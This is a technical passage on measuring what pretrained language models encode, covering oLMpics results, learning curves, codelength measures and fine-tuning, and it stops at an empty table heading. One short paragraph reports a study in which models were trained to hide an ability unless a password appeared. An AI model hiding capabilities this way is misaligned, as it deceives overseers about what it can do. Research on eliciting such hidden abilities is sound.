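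Finally, the researchers also froze the head's first layer and trained only its last, as a rough measure of how far the vectors are from a solution. They say that success here means a linear transformation of h is enough. Strictly, it means that a linear transformation of the first layer's output is enough, and that layer applies a non-linear transformation to h that it learned during pretraining.

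*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot experiment that supports using this stricter test. On grammatical tasks, probes with a hidden layer scored much higher than linear ones even on a RoBERTa with random weights, and some of those scores were close to the highest observed. A probe that does well on an untrained network reveals little about what pretraining contributed.

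### Comparing ages

Talmor and colleagues tested the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They also tested BERT-WWM, a variant whose pretraining hid whole words instead of single word pieces. For the age task they trained the head on ages from 43 to 120 and tested it on ages from 15 to 38. The two ranges don't overlap, so the head could not succeed by memorising which ages count as old. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and guessing scores 50:

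| Model | Zero-shot | MAX | WS | MAX, last layer only | WS, last layer only | Loss without language | Loss with nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 51 | 31 |
| BERT-WWM | 70 | 100 | 82 | 85 | 69 | 15 | 13 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68 | 91 | 75 | 84 | 69 | 25 | 24 |
| BERT-large | 50 | 57 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT-base | 49 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
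| GloVe baseline | 49 | 79 | 58 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

RoBERTa-large's result is easy to interpret. The model was right 98% of the time before any training, so its learning curve had almost no room to rise. Pretraining is the only likely source of this ability, and the controls support that conclusion. The baseline learned slowly, training only the last layer made hardly any difference, and RoBERTa-large fell to chance without the sentence. The zero-shot score is the main evidence, and the learning curve only confirms it.

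BERT-WWM also reached 100%, but it started at 70%. When only the last layer could change, its WS was 69, so on average training did not improve on its starting accuracy, though its best score was 85%. It kept most of its accuracy when the language was removed from the input. Talmor and colleagues conclude that BERT-WWM learned the task partly during fine-tuning, which seems right.

A model's WS does not show how quickly it improved. A WS of 82 could come from a model that stays at 70% up to 250 examples and then jumps to 100%, or from one that reaches about 81% after 62 examples, stays there through 2,000, and gets to 100% only at 4,000.

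RoBERTa-large was much better than BERT-WWM at comparing ages in a sentence, but worse at learning to compare two bare numbers in the control without language. BERT-WWM had a WS of 82 with the sentence and lost 15 points without it, which leaves at least 67, while RoBERTa-large was at about 50. RoBERTa-large seems to make the comparison available at the blank only when the sentence calls for one. BERT-base and BERT-large had the same examples and the same kind of head as BERT-WWM but made almost no progress. BERT-WWM's vectors must therefore carry some information from pretraining about the order of the numbers, even without a sentence, and its learning depended on that information.

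BERT-large's best score was 57%, well below the GloVe baseline's 79%. The baseline's head receives every word in the sentence, including both ages, while BERT-large's head receives only the vector at the blank. The low score shows only that this vector doesn't hold the comparison in a form the head can learn from 4,000 examples. The vectors at the two ages may well still contain the ages themselves.

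### The other masked-word tasks

The remaining five tasks show a range of curves. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy, WS and MAX, in that order:

| Task | Chance | RoBERTa-large | BERT-WWM | GloVe baseline | RoBERTa-large's loss without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object comparison | 50 | 84 / 88 / 91 | 55 / 65 / 81 | 46 / 57 / 74 | 26 |
| Antonym negation | 50 | 75 / 85 / 91 | 57 / 70 / 81 | 47 / 67 / 80 | 21 |
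| Always-never | 20 | 14 / 44 / 55 | 10 / 46 / 57 | 20 / 46 / 56 | 5 |
| Taxonomy conjunction | 33 | 45 / 50 / 56 | 46 / 48 / 52 | 33 / 33 / 47 | 3 |
| Multi-hop comparison | 33 | 29 / 36 / 49 | 33 / 41 / 65 | 34 / 35 / 48 | 2 |

In **object comparison**, the model must choose, for instance, whether an airplane is usually much "larger" or "smaller" than a house. The training items compare animals and the test items compare other objects, so training can teach the form of the question but not the sizes of the test objects. RoBERTa-large started at 84% and rose to 91%, and Talmor and colleagues conclude that it encodes the ability to compare sizes. The baseline reached 74%, so fixed word vectors already contain some of the needed information. This makes the evidence slightly weaker than it is for ages.

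They also list RoBERTa-large's zero-shot answers for eight objects, from a nail to the sun, with every pair in both orders. It got 9 of the 56 questions wrong, and each time it gave the right answer when the objects were in the other order. It therefore contradicted itself on 9 of the 28 pairs. For example, it answered "larger" both for an airplane against a house and for a house against an airplane. Four of the nine pairs include the sun, which it rated smaller than a table in one order. A model that looked up two sizes and compared them would not usually contradict itself, even when it was wrong. RoBERTa-large clearly has a lot of information about size, but it may not place objects on a single scale.

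**Antonym negation** uses sentences such as "It was ___ hot, it was really cold", where the candidates are "not" and "really". Half the items pair opposites and half pair synonyms, so the model has to tell the two apart. RoBERTa-large scored 75% before training, and its WS of 85 is far above the baseline's 67, so it had a head start. Training seems to have added something too, since it raised the model's score by 16 points, and the model reached only 84% when just the last layer was trainable. The three BERT models have a WS between 68 and 70 and a MAX of 81 or 82, against 67 and 80 for the baseline, so pretraining gave them almost no advantage on this task.

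**Always-never** looks similar on paper. The model completes sentences such as "A chicken ___ has horns" with one of five words from "never" to "always". All the language models improved a great deal with training, and RoBERTa-large went from 14% to 55%. Seen alone, that curve might suggest knowledge that needed a little coaxing. But the GloVe baseline reached 56% and had a slightly higher WS. RoBERTa-large also lost only 3 points when nonsense replaced the key words. Whatever the models achieved here, they mostly learned from the task examples. (One sentence in the paper's summary lists always-never among RoBERTa-large's successes, apparently in place of age comparison. The detailed results show a clear failure.)

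Before training, every language model except BERT-large did worse than guessing, so their pretraining gave them misleading preferences. Talmor and colleagues suggest that *reporting bias* may play a part, because people rarely write down that a rhinoceros has no fur when everybody knows it. BERT-WWM, the best model, almost never answered "rarely" or "often", though these were the right answers for nearly a fifth of the training items. Always answering "sometimes" would have scored 35.5%, so 57% is less impressive than it looks next to the 20% chance level.

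The curves for **taxonomy conjunction** start above chance and barely rise. A typical sentence is "A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of ___", with "vehicle", "boat" and "airplane" as candidates. The five language models scored between 45% and 53% zero-shot, and the best reached only 59% after training. The training and test concepts come from different branches of the taxonomy, so again the examples could not teach the tested facts directly.

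The errors explain the flat curves quite well. RoBERTa-large tends to answer "bird" when asked for a category that includes both a crow and a horse. When a wrong option was closer to one of the two concepts than the right answer was, the models chose it about 80% of the time and ignored the other concept. They evidently had information about what a crow is but could not use it to find a category that fits both animals, and more training of the head did not fix this. Replacing the key words with nonsense did not reduce the language models' performance, which also suggests that they were not processing the word "both".

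**Multi-hop comparison** adds one step to the age task. Given a sentence that begins "When comparing a 23, a 38 and a 31 year old", the model has to choose whether the first, second or third is the oldest. RoBERTa-large, which compared two ages almost perfectly, was at chance here, with a MAX of 49 against the baseline's 48. Its ability to compare two ages did not carry over to three, or at least not in a form the head could use.

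BERT-WWM reached 65%, but only as the training set approached 4,000 examples, and it never got past 36% when only the last layer was trainable. This is what we would expect if the model learned the task during training. Pretraining still mattered, because BERT-large had the same architecture and training examples but reached only 35%. Neither "already encoded" nor "learned from the examples" fully describes this result, since BERT-WWM's pretrained vectors made the task learnable but the model still needed many examples to learn it.

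Differences in word frequency between the two models' pretraining texts explain little of RoBERTa-large's advantage over BERT-WWM. Talmor and colleagues measured how common each task's words were in each text. They found a correlation of only 0.22 between which model did better on a task and which model's text used the task's words more often. This is a crude test, because it covers only eight tasks and counts single words, so it would miss repeated phrases.

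### Ages in place of birth years

RoBERTa-large's 98% on ages is the strongest result in oLMpics, so Talmor and colleagues tested how much it depends on context. They wrote a second sentence about birth years, "A person born in 1980 is ___ than me in age", which ends "If i was born in 2000". Here the person with the *smaller* number is older. They then swapped the numbers, putting typical ages into the birth-year sentence and typical years into the age sentence. These are RoBERTa-large's zero-shot results:

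| | Typical ages as numbers | Typical birth years as numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about ages | 98% | always answers "older" |
| Sentence about birth years | 12% | 76% |

RoBERTa-large was right 76% of the time when the numbers looked like years, which shows that it could reverse the comparison. When the same sentence contained numbers that looked like ages, it was right only 12% of the time. It treated someone "born in 21" as younger than someone "born in 35", as if the numbers were ages. Its answers seem to have depended on the numbers and hardly at all on the words "born in".

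An accuracy of 12% is further from chance than 76% is, since reversing the model's answers would give 88%. RoBERTa-large therefore distinguished the larger number from the smaller one very well, but misinterpreted what the numbers meant. When it always answered "older", however, it showed no sign of comparing the numbers. Talmor and colleagues note that the model slightly favours "older" in neutral sentences, so it may default to that answer when it has no better basis for choosing.

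Perhaps RoBERTa-large had learned that larger numbers go with "older" when they are typical ages and with "younger" when they are typical years, rather than learning to compare numbers in general. This would explain the 98%, 76% and 12% results. It doesn't explain why the model gave the same answer every time in the fourth case, since years in the age sentence should then have led to the wrong answer most of the time. A general ability to compare numbers and apply the result to the sentence fits the results even less well, because accuracy would then have been high in all four cases.

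The statement that RoBERTa-large "encodes" age comparison therefore needs some qualification. The evidence supports only the claim that the pretrained head can use the vector at the blank to identify who is older when the sentence is about ages and those ages are in the usual human range. The original task could not have revealed this limit because its training and test ages, though they did not overlap, were all plausible or close to it. A learning curve measures only what a learner can extract from the kind of sentence in the test set.

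However, these failures are all zero-shot, and Talmor and colleagues report no learning curves for the swapped sentences. In the 12% case, a few examples might teach the head to reverse its answers. It could then get the original age sentences wrong, unless h also encodes which kind of sentence it came from. Training on a mixture of both kinds would test whether h encodes this.

### Newer models

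In 2021 Liu and colleagues reused the zero-shot part of oLMpics without the learning curves. They repeated RoBERTa-base's pretraining, saved the model at about 62 points during it, and ran the tasks on each saved version. Accuracy on object comparison stayed at chance throughout. Accuracy on antonym negation rose quickly, fell, and began to rise again near the end, so the finished model's score depended on when training stopped. Accuracy on always-never was highest before pretraining began. This fits the finished models' below-chance scores on that task and supports the idea that pretraining gave them misleading preferences about these sentences.

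*Life after BERT* (2022) extended the tests to 29 models, including T5, BART and ALBERT, because earlier analyses had usually covered only one or two model families. Experiments on newer models use different questions but find some of the same dependence on context. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion weights on comparisons such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked each model for the two lengths. The values a model gave usually implied the right answer more often than its direct comparison did, so the models often had the facts and still chose wrongly. Of the three shortcuts studied, the order in which the question named the two items had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. RoBERTa-large's contradictory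 answers about houses and airplanes look like an early example of this.

The larger models in that study relied more on their own figures, especially when the figures were accurate. All the models relied on their own figures more when they could write out their reasoning first. BERT and RoBERTa couldn't do this because they had to produce the answer in a single blank. A failure on a one-word test in 2019 therefore doesn't mean that a model would fail if it could work through the question in steps.

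In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that models compared two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. When the notations were mixed, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, while GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, scored 94%. Yet linear probes on the open models' frozen representations were right 93% to 99% of the time. Mistral-7B's answers were exactly 50% correct, no better than guessing, but its probe scored 96%.

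Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to estimate how large a number is. A probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation was almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.998. A probe trained only on decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. So the representations contain a common scale for both notations, but a probe trained on only one may learn a different rule that works only for that notation. Similarly, a head trained only on ages could miss a rule that also works for birth years, even if the frozen vectors support one.

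## How can a learning curve be reduced to a number?

WS, the weighted average from oLMpics, depends on its creators' choice of weights. Other researchers have looked for summaries with a more definite meaning. Whitney and colleagues showed that the main candidates can all be read off one plot of the probe's loss against the number of labelled examples.

A probe assigns a probability to every possible label, and its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits for 0.9 and 6.6 bits for 0.01, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily, whereas accuracy counts all mistakes equally. L(n) is the average loss on new examples after training on n examples. Each curve is specific to one representation and one learner, which includes the probe's design and training method.

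| Measure | Formula | Where it is on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a fixed size | L(n) | The height of the curve at n |
| Mutual information | H(Y) − L(∞) | How far the curve ends up below H(Y), the uncertainty about the label Y |
| Online codelength | L(0) + L(1) + … + L(n−1) | The area under the curve up to n |
| Sample complexity | The smallest n with L(n) ≤ ε | The point where the curve first comes down to a target loss ε |
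| Surplus description length | The sum over all n of max(0, L(n) − ε) | The area between the curve and the target |

Accuracy at a fixed n, like L(n), is the value of a learning curve at a single point, but the curve plots accuracy instead of loss. The formula for mutual information holds only if the probe is flexible enough to learn the true relation between vectors and labels given unlimited examples.

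### Online codelength

Voita and Titov explain online codelength with a story about two people. Alice has a set of representations and their labels. Bob has the same representations but no labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them had the same trained probe, she could send each label at a cost of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to that label. But training the probe takes labels, and Bob has none. They get around this by agreeing in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure:

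1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. Their probes come out identical.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block of labels, and Bob uses his copy to decode them.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

The total cost is

online codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their representations)

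where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Nobody actually sends anything. A researcher trains the probes and adds up their losses. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and after each later block the total sent was about twice what it had been.

In the floating-objects example, both invented models ended at 91% accuracy after 4,000 examples, but Model A reached that accuracy after 60. Suppose each probe's confidence matches its accuracy, so a probe that is right 91% of the time gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.91. Its average loss is then −0.91 log₂ 0.91 − 0.09 log₂ 0.09 = 0.436 bits.

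| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Model A, bits per label | Model A, bits | Model B, bits per label | Model B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | no probe | 1 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 61–250 | 60 | 0.436 | 83 | 0.997 | 189 |
| 251–1,000 | 250 | 0.436 | 327 | 0.958 | 719 |
| 1,001–4,000 | 1,000 | 0.436 | 1,308 | 0.741 | 2,223 |
| Total | | | 1,778 | | 3,191 |

The labels would take 4,000 bits to send without a probe. The two models have the same final accuracy, but Model B's code is 1.8 times as long because its probe took longer to become useful. Like WS, this measure does not count zero-shot accuracy, since the first block is sent without a probe.

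Most of Model A's 1,778 bits come from mistakes that its probe never stops making. If Alice and Bob had both started with the final probe, the 4,000 labels would have taken 4,000 × 0.436 = 1,744 bits. That leaves 34 bits for Model A, and the same calculation leaves 1,447 for Model B. Voita and Titov attribute this kind of remainder to the probe itself, meaning everything it had to learn from the labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area under the curve and above the final loss.

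This interpretation is not obviously correct, because the bits Alice sends encode only labels, not weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of it. The excess codelength is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, if one measures that length relative to the weights that the same training procedure tends to produce on those inputs.

### Control tasks and the ELMo result

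Hewitt and Liang's general recipe for a control task is to draw a random label independently for each word in the vocabulary, so that the label depends only on the word. For parts of speech, they drew from the 45 real tags at about their real frequencies. For the task of finding the word that each word depends on, they randomly assigned every vocabulary word one of three rules, which attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. In these control tasks, a probe can only guess the labels of words that were absent from its training data.

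Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and control accuracy *selectivity*, and used it to choose better probes. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Pimentel and colleagues object that choosing probes this way favours those that are bad at memorising. They argue that memorising is a large part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one by one.

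Voita and Titov wanted a measure that would separate the two tasks without any tuning of the probe. They took one of the least selective designs, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and computed both accuracy and online codelength:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
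| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 1, the accuracies for real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the code for random tags is more than five times as long. Averaged over the 950,028 words of the training set, the code lengths are about 0.10 bits per word for real tags and 0.56 for random ones. Without a probe, each tag would take log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

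The advantage of codelength over accuracy is clearest at layer 0. There the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, presumably because a random tag depends only on the word, while the right part of speech for a word like "love" depends on the sentence. But the probe needs a lot of data to memorise the random tags, so their code is still longer.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. At layer 0, eight of them were more accurate on the control task than on the real tags, but the control code was longer in all ten. Codelength also ranked ELMo's layers more consistently. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 was slightly more accurate depended on the random seed, but layer 1's code was clearly shorter with every seed they tried. At layer 1, the control codes varied much more across the ten designs, from 477 to 790 kilobits, than the codes for the real tags,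 which ranged from 87 to 96.

They also measured codelength a second way, in which Alice sends a compressed version of the probe's weights and then the labels. The results at layer 1 were similar to those from the first method, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control task's random tags. The second method removes unneeded units from the probe as it trains. The two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

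The gap between 96 and 515 kilobits does not measure what ELMo learned in pretraining. Whenever a new word appears in the control task, its tag is unpredictable, so Alice needs the full number of bits to send it, whatever the representation. The 515 kilobits therefore partly reflect the size of the vocabulary. Real tags would also have a shorter code than random ones under many representations that involve no pretraining, because word endings and neighbouring words make real tags easier to predict. The control task shows that the probe has found a real regularity, but it cannot show whether pretraining made that regularity easier to find.

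### Comparison with an untrained network

To find out what pretraining contributed, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. Both versions thus start from the same trained word vectors, and the comparison concerns only what the upper layers learned about combining words. They ran seven tasks with a different probe and different data from before, so the part-of-speech figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. These are four of the tasks, with codelengths in kilobits:

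| Task | Accuracy, trained layer 1 | Accuracy, random layer 1 | Code, trained layer 1 | Code, random layer 1 | Code, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 | 60 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2% | 69.1% | 8.8 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

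A random network is surprisingly accurate. On parts of speech it is only two points behind the trained one, because even random weights mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use it. The codelengths separate the networks more clearly. The random network's code is about 1.5 times as long for parts of speech and 1.9 times as long for phrase types. On the third task its code is longer than layer 0's, so randomly mixed context made the labels harder to learn than no context, even though the final accuracy was slightly higher (90.7% against 89.9%).

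Voita and Titov conclude that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This holds if the gain is measured by how many times shorter each code is than a code without a probe. For parts of speech, that factor rises from 24.5 at layer 0 to 58.8 with trained weights and 38.5 with random ones. Measured in bits, however, the random network gains more than half as much, saving 168 kilobits compared with layer 0 while the trained one saves 270. The trained network gains more on both measures, but the size of its advantage depends on which is used.

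### Choosing a target instead of a dataset size

As more labels are sent, codelength grows and the ranking of two representations can change. Whitney and colleagues found this with ELMo too. With 461 training examples, layer 0 had the shortest code. With 474,838, layer 1 had the shortest and layer 0 the longest, so a researcher with only the smaller dataset would have picked the representation that was worst with the larger one.

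They found a similar reversal on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One representation came from a network trained to classify photographs, one was the raw pixels, and one was a summary of eight numbers from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress the digits and reconstruct them:

| | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
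| Loss after 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Codelength for 31,936 examples | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | more than 31,936 |

(These losses use natural logarithms, so 0.1 is about 0.14 bits.) The autoencoder is best after 60 examples and worst after 31,936. At the larger size, its codelength is still shorter than that of the raw pixels because its probe made fewer mistakes early on, and the sum includes those early losses.

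The last row of the table is sample complexity, the number of examples the probe needs to reach a performance target that the researcher sets in advance. If the data run out first, the result is a lower bound. With only 60 examples, none of the three representations reached the target, so sample complexity could not have ranked them. For the floating objects and a target of 0.5 bits, Model A needs at most 60 examples and Model B needs between 1,000 and 4,000.

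Sample complexity depends only on where the curve crosses the target. Surplus description length also measures how far the curve was above the target before that point. With the final loss of 0.436 bits as the target, it gives the 34 and 1,447 bits calculated above, as long as neither curve falls any further. Whitney and colleagues recommend surplus description length for comparing representations in research. They suggest setting the target to the loss that a large model reaches when trained on all the raw data, which guarantees that the target is attainable. Both measures would be infinite if the target were below the lowest possible loss.

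Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, remove the need to choose a target. Their measure, which they designed for fine-tuning, uses the loss that the final model actually reaches on held-out data:

excess description length = online codelength − n × (final held-out loss)

Since the final loss is never lower than the best possible loss, the result is never larger than a surplus description length that uses the best possible loss as its target. It can be negative if training makes the model worse. If labels are drawn at random for each example, its expected value is zero, because the old labels don't help predict the new ones. This would not hold for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where a word keeps its random tag, so the probe learns something that helps on the test set and the measure would count it. A large value shows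 that the model learned a lot from the labels, but what it learned may have nothing to do with language.

### An example in which the rankings cross

Whitney and colleagues use a parity task to show how the ranking of two representations depends on n. The label is whether the bits at certain secret positions in a string contain an odd or even number of 1s. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit that matches the correct label unless random noise flips it. For example, the string could have 100 bits, and the noise could flip 10% of the labels.

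With the noisy label, the best strategy is to copy it. This gives 90% accuracy from the start, and more examples never improve it. The loss stays at −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits per label.

With the raw string, the learner that solves equations for the secret positions can predict a new label only if the new string is a combination of strings it has already seen. This almost never happens until it has nearly 100 independent strings, so its accuracy stays close to 50%. Once it has 100, it can solve for the positions and predict every label correctly. Alice needs 1 bit to send the label of each independent string, because the learner has only a 50% chance of guessing it, and no bits to send the rest. The total is 100 bits, however many labels she sends.

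| Labelled examples | Accuracy, noisy label | Accuracy, raw string | Codelength, noisy label | Codelength, raw string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 50% | 23 bits | 50 bits |
| 150 | 90% | 100% | 70 bits | 100 bits |
| 300 | 90% | 100% | 141 bits | 100 bits |

The raw string overtakes the noisy label near n = 100 when measured by accuracy, but only near n = 213 when measured by codelength, because 0.469n must exceed 100. The codelength figure ignores the small added codelength from learning that the noisy label is worth copying. Between those two points, the measures rank the representations differently.

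Setting a target removes n from the comparison, but the ranking now depends on the target. If the target is a loss of 0.5 bits, the noisy label reaches it almost immediately and the raw string needs about 100 examples. If the target is 0.1 bits, the raw string still needs about 100 examples, but the noisy label never reaches it, so its surplus description length is infinite. Both rankings are reasonable, since the noisy label is better for someone who needs a rough answer quickly. The advantage of a target is that the researcher has to state what level of performance matters, whereas n is often just the size of the available dataset.

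### Mutual information and the raw input

Mutual information depends on neither n nor a target, but it can never favour a representation over its raw input. The reason is the same as for BERT's vectors and the sentence. For any representation φ(X) of an input X, it takes the form of the data-processing inequality:

I(φ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

In the parity example, the raw string has 1 bit of mutual information with the label, and the noisy label has 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information therefore ranks the raw string higher, even for someone with only 50 examples, which are too few to learn anything from the raw string. It corresponds to the end of the learning curve, at infinite n, but people usually use pretrained models to avoid needing so many examples.

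A real probe is imperfect, so its loss is at least as high as the uncertainty that remains about T, and H(T) minus that loss can only underestimate the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that the most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They saw no difference, in terms of information, between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. They also recognised that a perfect probe would measure how much a sentence determines about its own grammar, which is a fact about language and not about BERT.

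A year later two members of the same team proposed a remedy. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much a representation helps a learner who has seen only N examples. The learner starts with a prior over possible rules and updates it on the data d_N. *Bayesian mutual information* is the difference between two losses:

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

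H_θ(T | d_N) is the learner's average loss when it predicts the property T using only how often each label occurred among the N examples. H_θ(T | R, d_N) is its average loss when it can also use the representation R. The subscript θ indicates that the probabilities are the learner's beliefs, which may be wrong, though the averages are taken over real data.

The data-processing inequality does not hold for this quantity, so a representation can provide more information than its raw input. At N = 50 in the parity example, the noisy label provides about 0.53 bits and the raw string almost none. Past 100 examples, the raw string provides the full bit. The value is zero with no data and approaches ordinary mutual information as the data grows without limit, if the learner's prior allows for the true rule.

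The value can also be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on training sets that ranged from a single example to a whole collection of parsed sentences, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. When they had little English data for labelling grammatical relations, probes using vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT made worse predictions than label frequencies alone. With so many numbers per word and so few examples, the probes fitted chance patterns. Simple word vectors without context did improve on label frequencies with the same amount of data. With plenty of English data, ALBERT's vectors provided the most information.

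In practice this is close to an ordinary learning curve. The experiments used a single best set of weights from standard training, because the full range of the learner's beliefs is too hard to compute. The plotted value at each N is the loss of a simple baseline minus the loss of a probe. This difference is sensible to plot because it has a meaningful zero, but reducing the curve to one number still requires picking an N.

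Pimentel and Cotterell argue that surplus description length grows without limit as data accumulate, which is partly why they prefer their own measure. Whitney and colleagues describe the same quantity as bounded. Whether it is bounded depends on the target loss. If the target is the lowest possible loss, the curve may approach it forever without reaching it, and a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n has a sum that grows like log n. If the target is slightly higher, the curve reaches it after a finite number of examples and the sum stops there. Whitney and colleagues use a chosen target in their experiments, so the quantity they compute is finite whenever the probe can get below that target.

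### Predicting label needs from geometry

All of these measures require training a probe many times on datasets of different sizes. (A further option is to fit a formula to the curve.) Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, try to predict how many labels a task needs from a single probe. A linear probe for two classes divides the space of vectors with a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues count how many held-out examples lie very close to it:

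boundary mass = (share of examples within distance w of the boundary) / (w × share of examples in the smaller predicted class)

The idea is that a probe with few labels will get the examples near the boundary wrong. The main test used four frozen image models and 40 pairs of classes from a set of small photographs. Label need was defined as the number of examples per class required to reach 90% of the best full-data accuracy. Existing diagnostics, such as the probe's accuracy and its margins, explained 73.4% of the variation in label need, and adding boundary mass raised this only to 74.9%. In another test, boundary mass was measured with a probe trained on just two images per class, and its rank correlation with the number of labels eventually needed was between 0.78 and 0.83. These tasks were easy, needing an average of five to seven images per class, and the main experiments did not include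 language models.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues doubled the vectors' components perpendicular to the boundary, and the average number of labeled images needed per class fell from 3.62 to 2.08. Stretching the vectors along the boundary had almost no effect. A stretch is reversible, so it lowered the sample complexity without changing the mutual information. However, they had found the direction to stretch with a probe trained on all the labels, so the stretched vectors already contained a strong hint about the answer.

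## What changes when the whole model is fine-tuned?

Full fine-tuning changes the model's representations during the experiment, while training on a frozen model does not. After 60 examples, the researcher is no longer testing quite the same model that pretraining produced, so a good score may come from features learned in pretraining, features learned during fine-tuning, or both.

### What one training step can change

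Suppose a task has two labels, 0 and 1, and a linear head. The model's score for an input x is s(x) = w·h(x), where h(x) is the representation and w is the head's list of weights. The usual logistic formula turns this score into a probability p for label 1. One step of gradient descent on a training example (x, y), with learning rate η, then changes the score of some other input x′ by:

frozen model: Δs(x′) = η (y − p) [h(x)·h(x′)]

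full fine-tuning: Δs(x′) ≈ η (y − p) [h(x)·h(x′) + g(x)·g(x′)]

The list g(x) records how much s(x) would change if each pretrained weight changed slightly. The second formula is accurate for small steps.

In a frozen model, training on an example about cork affects the answer about a raft only to the extent that their vectors overlap, and pretraining has fixed that overlap. If two inputs have identical vectors, training cannot make the head answer them differently.

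Full fine-tuning adds the term g(x)·g(x′), which is large when the same pretrained weights influence both scores. Through this term, training can strengthen a feature that h already contains, bring in information from a lower layer or another word in the sentence, or combine existing pieces into a feature the model had never computed. All three can produce the same accuracy, so a fine-tuned curve doesn't separate reading out old features from building new ones. Pretraining also affects g, because the pretrained weights determine which inputs share weights, so a model can quickly learn something it could not do before.

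### Reading the two curves together

Plotting both curves for the same model and task helps. In the table below, "fast" means the model needs far fewer examples than a network of the same design with random weights.

| | Fine-tuned curve fast | Fine-tuned curve slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen curve fast** | The pretrained vectors already made the needed information accessible. *Rival reading:* the task contains an easy cue that these vectors happen to expose. | The information was accessible, but the training settings made full fine-tuning inefficient or unstable. *Rival reading:* the frozen curve levels off early at a low accuracy and only looks fast. |
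| **Frozen curve slow** | Pretraining left useful material in the network, but not where the head could read it. *Rival reading:* the examples taught the ability, and pretraining only made the network quick to train. | The examples taught most of what the model learned. *Rival reading:* the ability was there, but the wording, the new head or the training settings hid it. |

The bottom left cell is the hardest to interpret because pretraining contributes something under both readings, which differ on whether the ability existed before the model was trained on the task examples. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) shows that an ability can exist and still be out of reach while the weights stay fixed. The experimenters trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning brought out the ability that their most resistant models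 were hiding. The experimenters knew the ability was there because they had hidden it, but one can't know this about an ordinary pretrained model.

### Two tasks that train every weight

Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for the two oLMpics tasks with longer answers. The model processes the question with each of three candidate answers in turn. A new head converts the vector at the first position into a score for each candidate, and the model chooses the candidate with the highest score. The head starts with random weights, so zero-shot accuracy doesn't measure what the pretrained model encodes.

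**Property conjunction** questions are about something that has two properties, as in "What is located in a street and is related to octagon?" The answer is a street sign, and each wrong option has one of the properties. A car is located in a street, and math is related to octagons. **Encyclopedic composition** includes questions such as when the band John Lennon played in first formed. The wrong options are close to the answer, such as a nearby year. The baseline for both tasks is ESIM, the small network from the inoculation experiments, with GloVe word vectors. Guessing scores 33%.

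| | Property conjunction, WS | Property conjunction, MAX | Composition, WS | Composition, MAX |
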